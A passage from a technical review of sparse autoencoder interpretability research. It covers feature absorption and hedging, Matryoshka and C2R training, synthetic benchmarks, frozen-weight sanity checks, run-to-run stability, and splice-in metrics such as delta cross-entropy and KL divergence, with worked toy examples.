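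Adjusting the sparsity did not solve the problem either. In SAEs with a low L0, first-letter latents were usually right when they fired but tended to miss many words. At a high L0, they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones. Average F1 scores were best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but the best L0 differed between letters, and no SAE matched the probe.

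### Hedging lowers the error itself

With two latents, squared error is indifferent between separating $p$ and $c$ and absorbing one into the other. With only one latent, it prefers a mixture. If the single latent points exactly along $p$, it reconstructs $p$ perfectly and misses $c$ on 5% of tokens, for a mean squared error of 0.050. Turning it by an angle $\theta$ towards $c$ changes the error to

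$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

This has a minimum of 0.038 at about 13 degrees. Normalised MSE falls from 0.21 to 0.16, while L0 stays at 0.25. The tilt helps for the same reason as in the example of A and B, except that the limit here is the number of latents that exist rather than the number that can fire.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a single-latent SAE on features with exactly these frequencies. In both the encoder and decoder, the latent's component along the specific feature was about a quarter of its component along the general one, close to the 0.24 calculated above. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the specific feature never occurs without the general one, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often.

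They then changed how the two features were related:

- When the features were independent, the latent learned only its own feature. The decoder offset absorbed the other one, at a strength equal to its frequency.
- When they were positively correlated but could occur separately, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty and not under a strong one. Here the mixture does make the latent fire more often.
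- When they were negatively correlated, the latent acquired a negative amount of the missing feature, and the penalty made no difference.

With two latents, the SAE recovered both correlated features exactly. The result for independent features also supports the idea that offsets explain why the trained SAEs in *Sparse but Wrong* mixed only correlated features.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language-model SAEs by widening SAEs they had already trained. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent, giving that feature its own latent should remove that part from the existing one. They added 64 latents to each SAE, continued training both the widened and the original version on the same text, and measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones. They then subtracted the movement along 64 random directions.

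On Gemma 2 2B, they tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below, and it was not zero at any width. In one case, they added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent learned to represent stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

Changing the width therefore replaces one problem with the other. A narrow SAE mixes features that have no latent of their own into the latents it does have, while in a wide SAE the general latents fail to fire on some inputs where they should.

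### Latents that break into smaller ones

To find out what a wider dictionary gains when its error falls, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. As the width grew from 3,072 to 98,304 latents, L0 stayed between 42 and 44 while the MSE fell from 1.89 to 1.14. A frontier plot shows this 40% reduction in error, but not whether the added latents represent new features or rearrange old ones.

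To distinguish new latents from repeated ones, researchers inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. The smaller SAE's error tended to fall if a latent added missing information. It tended to rise if the latent repeated something the SAE already represented, because the reconstruction then contained that part twice. The cosine similarity between decoder directions predicted the outcome fairly well, with a threshold of about 0.7. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE had no counterpart in the SAE half its size. One of them represented the phrase "make sure". When that latent was active, MSE rose from 2.70 to 3.29 in the smaller SAE and from 2.23 to 2.52 in the larger one. So reconstruction error can help locate a missing feature if researchers measure it on selected tokens.

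The remaining new latents had counterparts among the old ones. Replacing groups of old latents with the corresponding new ones lowered the error and, on average, L0. Some new latents resembled several old ones, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues then trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. It had 2,304 latents and rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions using about four latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, the language model GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's parts and had to choose the matching latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from random guessing.

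The meta-SAE's parts closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width, so many latents in the wide SAE seem to be combinations of latents in narrower ones. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. It is also a sparse autoencoder, so its parts need not be more fundamental than the latents it divides. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width is likely to yield a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they advise choosing the width for the task.

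### Splitting that reflects real structure

Not every split is a mistake. In the first-letter experiments, one SAE had separate latents for words beginning with lowercase "l" and capital "L". Chanin and colleagues did not consider this necessarily a problem, because both latents were easy to find and some tasks need the distinction. Treating the two differently can also help a model predict text. Similarly, the model may use "Einstein" as a single unit, even though a person can describe him as a German scientist.

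A general latent can also be missing without any loss of information. A researcher who knows all the specific latents for punctuation can recover the general category by checking whether any of them is active. Even absorption leaves evidence in the weights. In the punctuation example, the general latent has $-c$ in its encoder but not in its decoder, and Chanin and colleagues suggest that such mismatches could help reveal which features are special cases of others.

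The main disagreement is over whether the model uses the general feature as a unit. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* argues that it may, in which case a dictionary without a "punctuation" latent leaves out something the model relies on. For "short", experiments show that the model does use the general feature, because removing the "starts with S" component changed its answer. Few other properties have been tested in a comparable way. Clean splitting and absorption also differ in practical harm. A clean split gives the researcher several accurately labelled latents, whereas absorption leaves one latent whose label is wrong in cases that nobody has listed. That would be serious for a latent used to detect deception, since it could fail on the cases that matter.

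### How Matryoshka training trades error for fewer gaps

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by changing which sums the loss compares with the activation. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of nested dictionary sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, the loss is

$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{aux}$$

where $L_{aux}$ is the usual term for dead latents. A general latent in the smallest dictionary can no longer leave commas to a more specific latent outside it, because the smallest dictionary must reconstruct commas by itself.

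The punctuation example shows the effect. Let the smallest dictionary contain only the general latent and the full one contain both latents, and leave out $L_{aux}$:

| Dictionary | Error, general latent alone | Error, both latents | Nested loss | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.25 |
| Separate | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.30 |
| General latent tilted 7° towards $c$ | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.044 | 0.30 |

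The ordinary loss uses only the column for both latents. The nested loss makes absorption the worst of the three options, but it does not make the separate dictionary the best. The smallest dictionary is a very narrow SAE, so it hedges, and the total loss is lowest when the general latent tilts by 7 degrees. The specific latent tilts by the same angle, so the two remain at right angles. With this tilt, the full dictionary leaves 1.3% of the variance unexplained, while the other two options reconstruct perfectly. A frontier plot would therefore rank the tilted dictionary last, even though its general latent fires on every punctuation mark.

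Experiments support this. On artificial features arranged in a tree, a standard SAE's general latents did not activate when a more specific feature was present, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the features with only small overlaps. On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Matryoshka SAEs left slightly more variance unexplained than comparable SAEs but had much less absorption. Matryoshka SAEs were also better at detecting labelled properties and at removing chosen concepts from the model.

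In the hedging study, Chanin and colleagues tried to balance absorption and hedging by weighting each nested dictionary separately in the loss. Absorption subtracts specific features from a general latent's encoder and hedging adds them, so the right weight can make the two effects cancel. In an artificial case with three equally common specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave almost perfect latents. When the specific features differed in frequency, no single weight worked for all of them. The most common one still leaked into the general latent, and the rarest still caused a slight gap.

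On Gemma 2 2B, they used five nested dictionaries and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger. The resulting SAEs beat both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several tests. Higher weights did better on one test of concept removal, which they could not explain. Another limitation, raised in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), is that nesting does not ensure that separate training runs, or SAEs with different L0s, will learn the same general features.

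### Penalising overlap across a batch

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, try to reduce absorption without nested dictionaries. They attribute it to sparsity rules that consider each token separately, and add a penalty, cross-sample consistency regularisation, that considers a whole batch:

$$L_{C^2R} = \frac{1}{h} \sum_{i=1}^{h} \rho_i^2 \left( \lVert Z_i \rVert + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert \right)$$

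Here $h$ is the number of latents, and $Z_i$ is the list of latent $i$'s values on all tokens in the batch. Latent $j(i)$ is the other latent whose decoder direction is most similar to latent $i$'s, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity between the two directions, with negative values set to zero.

In a batch of 100 tokens from the punctuation example, 20 contain $p$ alone and 5 contain both features:

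| Dictionary | Sum of all values (L1) | $\lVert Z_1 \rVert + \lVert Z_2 \rVert$ | $\rho^2$ | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 30 | 7.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Absorbing | 27.1 | 7.63 | 0.5 | 3.82 |

The new penalty discourages absorption, which the L1 penalty encourages. The weight $\rho^2$ is essential here. If the merged latent takes over only a third of $p$'s strength on commas, the sum of the two lengths drops to 7.07, below its value for the separate dictionary. Jin and colleagues likewise prove that absorption raises this sum only beyond a certain degree. Of the 4,555 pairs of absorbing latents they checked in trained SAEs, 88.1% met this condition, and most of the rest showed only slight absorption.

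They tested the method on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, of which 60 to 120 were active. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and splitting but were the only design to lose some of the language model's predictive performance. Among the other designs, SAEs with the new penalty had the lowest rates of both, below plain BatchTopK and OrtSAE, which penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire. Absorption was also lower with different random seeds and on two 8-billion-parameter models.

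Jin and colleagues based their claim that the penalty does not harm reconstruction on the language model's predictions, not on normalised MSE. They chose the strongest penalty that did no visible harm, and reconstruction began to worsen at twice that strength. They also report the lowest composition of any design, but they measure composition by the average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour, which is almost the quantity that the penalty reduces. Their absorption result is stronger evidence because training does not use the first-letter test.

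The penalty also treats latents with similar directions as duplicates. Under the superposition hypothesis, some distinct features overlap, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress such features. In the colour example, where the true directions are 120 degrees apart, every cosine similarity is negative and the penalty is zero. If two of the colours were 60 degrees apart, the penalty would push the SAE away from the correct directions.

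## Tests against known features, random weights and repeated training

With artificial activations, researchers can check directly whether a new loss moves an SAE towards the correct directions. On real language models, they use indirect controls, comparing a trained SAE with one whose weights are partly random, one from a second training run, or one trained on the activations of an untrained model.

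### 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these features, with strengths that varied moderately around 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

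They ran the test in two versions. In the first, every feature occurred in 0.625% of samples. In the second, feature frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 6% of samples to one in 316,000.

| Feature frequencies | Explained variance | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | About 0.67 for the three designs other than TopK | 99.9% | Almost none (BatchTopK: 3 of 3,200) |
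| Unequal | About 0.71 for all four designs | 43% | 7–9% |

With unequal frequencies, an SAE that found 43% of the features and one that found 7% had about the same explained variance.

### Why common features dominate the error

Squared error weights each feature by how often it occurs and by the square of its strength. If the features are independent and nearly at right angles, leaving feature $i$ out of the reconstruction adds roughly

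$$p_i\,\mathbb{E}[c_i^2]$$

to the mean squared error, where $p_i$ is the share of samples that contain the feature and $c_i$ is its strength when present. All features in this test have the same distribution of strengths, so only frequency matters. The commonest feature counts about 20,000 times as much as the rarest.

The logarithmic spread of frequencies also gives the share of the total signal carried by the commonest fraction $q$ of features, which is close to $1 - e^{-9.9q}$:

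| Commonest features | Share of the signal |
|---|---|
| 7% | 50% |
| 9% | 59% |
| 43% | 99% |

An SAE can therefore account for about three fifths of the signal by finding 9% of the features. The rarer half of the features carry less than 1% of the signal, so missing all 1,600 of them would hardly change the score. This matches the results of Korznikov and colleagues, whose SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features, although Matryoshka SAEs found a few more of medium frequency and missed some of the most frequent ones.

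Real features also differ greatly in frequency, and a researcher may be looking for a rare one, even though missing it adds little to the average error. Measuring the error only on text that contains the feature, as Leask and colleagues did for "make sure", avoids this problem, but the researcher has to know about the feature first.

### Low error from wrong directions

Frequency cannot explain the results of the first version, because all features in it were equally common. The three features that BatchTopK recovered carried about 0.1% of the signal, yet the SAE explained two thirds of the variance. Nearly all of its reconstruction came from directions that matched no feature.

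A rough calculation shows that a good search through random directions could explain well over 80% of the variance. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for a given activation has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, and so accounts for 12% of its squared length. If we choose 20 directions one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left, and each removes about a tenth of the remainder, the error falls to 0.9²⁰, or 12%. An explained variance of 0.67 is therefore no evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

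The correct dictionary is hard for an ordinary SAE to use, because the SAE picks its latents in one step and the features in this test overlap heavily. By a similar estimate, if the encoder used the true directions, only about seven of its 20 highest raw values would belong to features that were present. The correct directions may therefore have little advantage over wrong ones in reconstruction error.

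This also affects how far the result applies to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure superposition by the average absolute cosine similarity between each feature and its closest neighbour. They calculate that a billion random directions in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would give about 0.15. The same formula gives about 0.36 for 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues regard their test as easy because its features are independent, but its high superposition makes it harder.

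They attribute TopK's success to its strict limit of 20 latents per sample, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. But in the first version, the actual number of features in a sample usually ranges from about 11 to 29, so the limit is often wrong. TopK's advantage did not appear in their language-model experiments, and they conclude that it was an artefact of the simplified setting.

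### SynthSAEBench: correlated features and hierarchies

*SynthSAEBench*, the artificial test that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built, comes closer to what researchers expect of language models. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active on each sample. Three steps produce an activation:

1. The generator draws a random number for each feature, and the feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold set by its frequency. The numbers partly depend on 25 shared random factors, which makes some features tend to fire together and others tend to fire apart.
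2. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
3. The generator multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because researchers assume that language models also have more features than an SAE has latents. Having fewer latents than features encourages hedging in SAEs.

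Two scores compare the latents with the known features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) tests the decoder directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature to maximise total similarity, then averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. The second score tests when the latents fire. It matches each latent to its most similar feature and calculates the F1 score for the latent as a detector of that feature.

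Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0s from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores but poor explained variance. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored similarly, in the middle on all three measures. The best F1 score was about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs failed to separate.

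The Matching Pursuit SAE had the highest explained variance of the designs but did poorly on both recovery scores. It selects latents one at a time, without a separate encoder. For a fixed number of steps, it picks the latent whose direction best fits what remains of the activation and subtracts that latent's contribution. This is the step-by-step search from the calculation above, except that the directions are trained.

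To test whether the search was exploiting overlap between features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, between 256 and 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap. As overlap grew, explained variance rose for Matching Pursuit but fell for every other design. Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 fell even as its explained variance rose.

The calculation with random directions suggests why. A 25-step search over 4,096 directions would explain roughly a third of the variance in 768 dimensions and two thirds in 256, because any activation is closer to some direction in a smaller space. Matching Pursuit can benefit fully from this, unlike an encoder that selects all its latents at once. A more powerful encoder can lower the error without learning better features, and Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger algorithms in 2023 because of this possibility.

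Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect, raising explained variance for every design except Matryoshka and slightly lowering F1. The two recovery scores can also move in opposite directions. When feature strengths varied more, MCC improved because the latents' directions were more accurate, but F1 fell because weakly active features were harder to distinguish from interference.

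Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same data. They measured recovery by the mean maximum cosine similarity between true and learned features:

| Design | Explained variance, $k$ = 20 | Recovery, $k$ = 20 | Explained variance, $k$ = 100 | Recovery, $k$ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
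| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

They present this as confirmation that recovery can be low when explained variance is high, which is true for three of the designs. But the two columns rank the designs in the same order at $k$ = 20, and at $k$ = 100 only JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which are almost level, swap places. A researcher who chose the design with the lowest error would also have got the best recovery.

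Matryoshka ranks last here but first in the results from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They changed its loss term for dead latents, which improved it noticeably, whereas Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their 100-dimensional test. The recovery scores differ as well. The relation between error and recovery therefore depends on which designs are compared and how well each is tuned.

### Recovery at similar sparsity

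A much smaller experiment allows a comparison of two SAE designs at several sparsity levels. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* trained a toy network to store 32 features in eight dimensions. The network kept 22 of them, and an average input contains about one of those 22. The study then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and counted a feature as recovered at a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, ignoring sign.

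| Design | L0 | Reconstruction loss | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| L1 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

Within each design, lowering L0 raised the loss and improved recovery. At an L0 of 9 to 11, TopK had less than a fifth of the L1 SAE's loss but recovered the same share of features. At an L0 of about 4, the design with the lower loss also recovered a larger share.

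Recovery scores can mislead because a latent's decoder direction can match a feature almost perfectly even if the latent never fires when the feature is present. The same study found this for 2 of 22 matched features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a degraded one. One cause is pairs of features that point in opposite directions. If the score ignores sign, a single latent matches both features but can fire for only one. MCC also ignores sign, though it uses each latent only once. A low F1 score would reveal a latent that does not fire for its matched feature.

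### Frozen weights on language models

On language models, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE that cannot learn properly does worse on the usual tests. They trained three frozen baselines, which are SAEs with some weights held at, or near, random values:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the decoder directions are random and fixed, and the encoder is trained.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder directions are random and fixed, so training can change only the thresholds at which latents fire and the decoder.
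- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each decoder direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of text. Besides explained variance, the researchers measured sparse probing accuracy, using either the best latent or the best five, and causal editing. The editing test swaps latent values between inputs, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. These are the averages over three seeds at an L0 of 160:

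| Design | Training | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Full | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK | Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| BatchTopK | Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| BatchTopK | Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| JumpReLU | Full | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.843 | 0.722 |
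| JumpReLU | Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| JumpReLU | Frozen Decoder | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU | Frozen Encoder | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.747 | 0.623 |

The interpretability test covered 200 latents from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini described each latent, then used the description to judge which of 100 passages activated the latent. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen one, compared with 0.50 for guessing. About 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

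Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs on all four kinds of test, and that passing these tests does not prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features. For reconstruction, "match" is too strong. In the single JumpReLU runs in the main text, explained variance was 0.85 with full training, 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder. The two frozen versions left more than two and a half times as much variance unexplained as the fully trained SAE. Even the Soft-Frozen Decoder, at 0.79, left about 40% more unexplained.

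Explained variance separated trained from frozen SAEs more reliably than the other measures. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 for causal editing. This is partly because explained variance barely changed between seeds, while probing scores often varied by 0.02 to 0.04. With three seeds, a gap in probing scores has to be large to be significant.

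The headline comparison for the other tests also uses the best baseline for each test, but no single baseline did about as well as the trained SAE on all of them. The Frozen Decoder came closest on probing but scored 0.55 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE. The Soft-Frozen Decoder equalled the trained SAE on editing, but its probing accuracy with five latents was 0.72, compared with the trained SAE's 0.85.

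On the other two layers, the editing test may be uninformative. Its score averages success at changing the target attribute with success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. All SAEs on those layers scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One frozen SAE on Llama had failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and chance-level probing results, but scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

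### How much a nearly random direction can learn

Korznikov and colleagues drew the Frozen Decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions tended to point where the activations vary most. With directions drawn evenly from the whole space, the BatchTopK version explained 0.43 of the variance instead of 0.57.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder did start from evenly drawn directions. Shi and colleagues summarise its results as showing that high scores can arise with directions that barely move from their random initialisation. But a cosine similarity of 0.8 still allows considerable movement. A direction of length 1 can be written as 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times a new direction at right angles to it. Training can choose the new direction freely, and that part accounts for 36% (0.6²) of the squared length.

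| Minimum similarity to the start | Squared length that can be learned | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

All rows are for BatchTopK with evenly drawn starting directions. Letting training choose 10% of each direction's squared length closes more than half of the gap in explained variance between fixed and fully trained directions. Explained variance then rises each time this limit is loosened. Causal editing scores also improve at first, so they respond to learning, but they level off before the limit is removed. Probing scores show no clear trend until the limit is removed.

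Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a Soft-Frozen latent has practically no chance of being able to reach a given feature's exact direction, but it can get partway. Its random starting direction is almost at right angles to the feature, so it can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. If ten latents do this for the same feature and fire together, their random parts largely cancel, and their sum has a similarity of about 0.92 with the feature. A Soft-Frozen SAE may therefore represent features through groups of latents.

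Korznikov and colleagues point out that if groups of latents explained the results, that would still undermine the usual practice of labelling latents one by one. They also doubt this explanation, because frozen SAEs stayed fairly close to trained ones even when the probe could use five latents. Five may be too few to test this, since the random parts of five latents cancel less completely than those of a larger group.

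Their result weakens the case for comparing designs by reconstruction. The Soft-Frozen versions of BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained as much variance as fully trained ReLU SAEs. A change of architecture can therefore improve the sparsity-reconstruction frontier by as much as tying the directions to random ones worsens it. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure. They describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

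### Training the same SAE twice

If an SAE finds the model's own features, a second training run with different random starting weights should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared such runs by matching the latents of two SAEs one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings agreed and the similarities were high. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of latents were shared between runs. ReLU SAEs were more stable across runs than TopK SAEs.

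Two SAEs trained with different seeds can have almost the same reconstruction error even when most of their latents differ. In the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, the explained variance of fully trained SAEs differed between seeds by about 0.001 or less.

The disagreement may matter less than one would expect from the 30% figure. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites Lan and colleagues' finding that the features of different SAEs span similar spaces, and Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do recur between runs. On this account, SAEs from different runs share a subspace but have different directions within it, much as a linear autoencoder's directions can be rotated without changing its reconstructions. A researcher who interprets individual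 latents still has no reason to prefer one run's directions to another's.

### More data, similar reconstructions, different latents

Ghosh and colleagues asked how much data an SAE needs before its latents settle. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. Their measure of reconstruction was loss recovered, not normalised MSE. They counted shared latents in the same way as Paulo and Belrose, with a threshold of 0.7 for both similarities. On Gemma 2 2B they found:

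| Design | Activations | Loss recovered, compared with the reference | Both matchings agree | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | −0.5 points | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | −0.2 points | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | −0.2 points | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | −0.7 points | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | −0.2 points | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | −0.2 points | 83% | 29% |

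With 1% of the data, the BatchTopK SAE was within one percentage point of the reference on loss recovered but shared only 2% of its latents. Between 25 and 50 million activations, loss recovered hardly changed, while the number of shared latents rose by 70%. The pattern was the same on Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, where BatchTopK shared 15% and 18% of its latents with the reference at 50 million activations.

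Agreement between the two matchings is much weaker evidence of a shared feature than it appears. In one pair, both matchings agreed but the directions had little in common. The latent from the smaller run responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its counterpart in the reference responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

Even the shared latents may overstate how much independent runs would have in common. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same position number in both SAEs. This is very unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of latents, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions stay close to their starting points early in training, when explained variance is already near its final value. Some latents could therefore match because they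 started in the same place. The reference is also only another trained SAE, so a latent that matches it is not necessarily correct.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on less data and one trained on more will converge to the same dictionary if four conditions hold. One condition is that all the dictionaries with the lowest possible loss are identical apart from the order of their latents. More data cannot help if several different dictionaries tie for the lowest loss.

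When the activations were selected to be far apart instead of at random, the SAEs recovered less of the language model's performance, but automated descriptions of their latents were more accurate in 79% of comparisons.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on untrained transformers, whose weights were random. Across several model sizes and layers, the latents scored about as high on automated interpretability tests as those from trained transformers, and measures of SAE quality were also broadly similar.

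Korznikov and colleagues list this result as evidence that SAEs find spurious features. But an untrained transformer still processes real text. The same word always enters it as the same vector, and random layers preserve some of that regularity. An SAE trained on these activations can learn a latent for a word or a group of words. The latent's description would be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the model had learned.

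The same could be true of some latents in an SAE trained on a real language model. Normalised MSE is computed only from activations and reconstructions, so it cannot distinguish structure the model has learned from structure already in its input. As a baseline, researchers can train another SAE on a randomly initialised copy of the model and look for latents that appear only in the SAE from the trained model.

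## Whether low error preserves what the model does

Normalised MSE also does not measure how the language model uses an activation. Later layers use each activation to predict the next token. They respond strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to changes in others, but squared error weights all directions equally.

Suppose a toy language model chooses between two tokens. Its activation has two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and it gives the first token a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-2x_1})$, so $x_2$ has no effect. For the activation (1, 1), that probability is 0.88. Two SAEs reconstruct this activation with the same squared error, 0.25. The one that returns (1, 0.5) leaves the probability at 0.88, while the one that returns (0.5, 1) lowers it to 0.73.

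With suitably chosen axes, the effect of a small error on a model's predictions is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i s_i\, e_i^2$$

where $e_i$ is the error along direction $i$ and $s_i$ is the sensitivity of the predictions to that direction. Squared error is the same kind of sum with every weight equal.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that an SAE trained to minimise squared error may use much of its limited capacity on features that reduce the error but hardly influence the model's output. An SAE with room for every feature would also learn the important ones.

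### The splicing test

To measure the effect on the output, researchers splice the reconstruction into the language model:

1. They run the model on a text and record $P$, its probabilities for each next token.
2. They run it on the same text again, but replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions.
3. The later layers continue from the reconstructions and produce new probabilities, $Q$.
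4. The researchers compare $P$ and $Q$ over many tokens.

One comparison is the rise in cross-entropy, also called delta cross-entropy. If $t_n$ is the token that actually comes next at position $n$, it is

$$\Delta CE = CE_{SAE} - CE_{orig} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln \frac{P_n(t_n)}{Q_n(t_n)}$$

Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary and weights each by its original probability. At one position it is

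$$KL(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

In the toy model, let the first token be the correct one:

| Reconstruction of (1, 1) | Squared error | Probability of first token | ΔCE | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.186 | 0.067 |
| (1.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0.95 | −0.078 | 0.041 |

In the last row, the error makes the model more confident in the correct token, so the cross-entropy falls. KL divergence, which is never negative, is still positive here because the model's predictions changed. If the text followed the model's own probabilities exactly, the average ΔCE would equal the KL divergence.

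ΔCE and KL divergence can disagree on real text. Suppose a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and splicing changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, ΔCE is 0, but the KL divergence is 0.42. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, prefers KL divergence for this reason. A commenter on his post replied that changes among incorrect tokens may be noise that an SAE doesn't need to reproduce. Gurnee agreed the concern was fair, but pointed out that KL divergence gives little weight to tokens the original model considered unlikely.

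### How a zero baseline flatters the score

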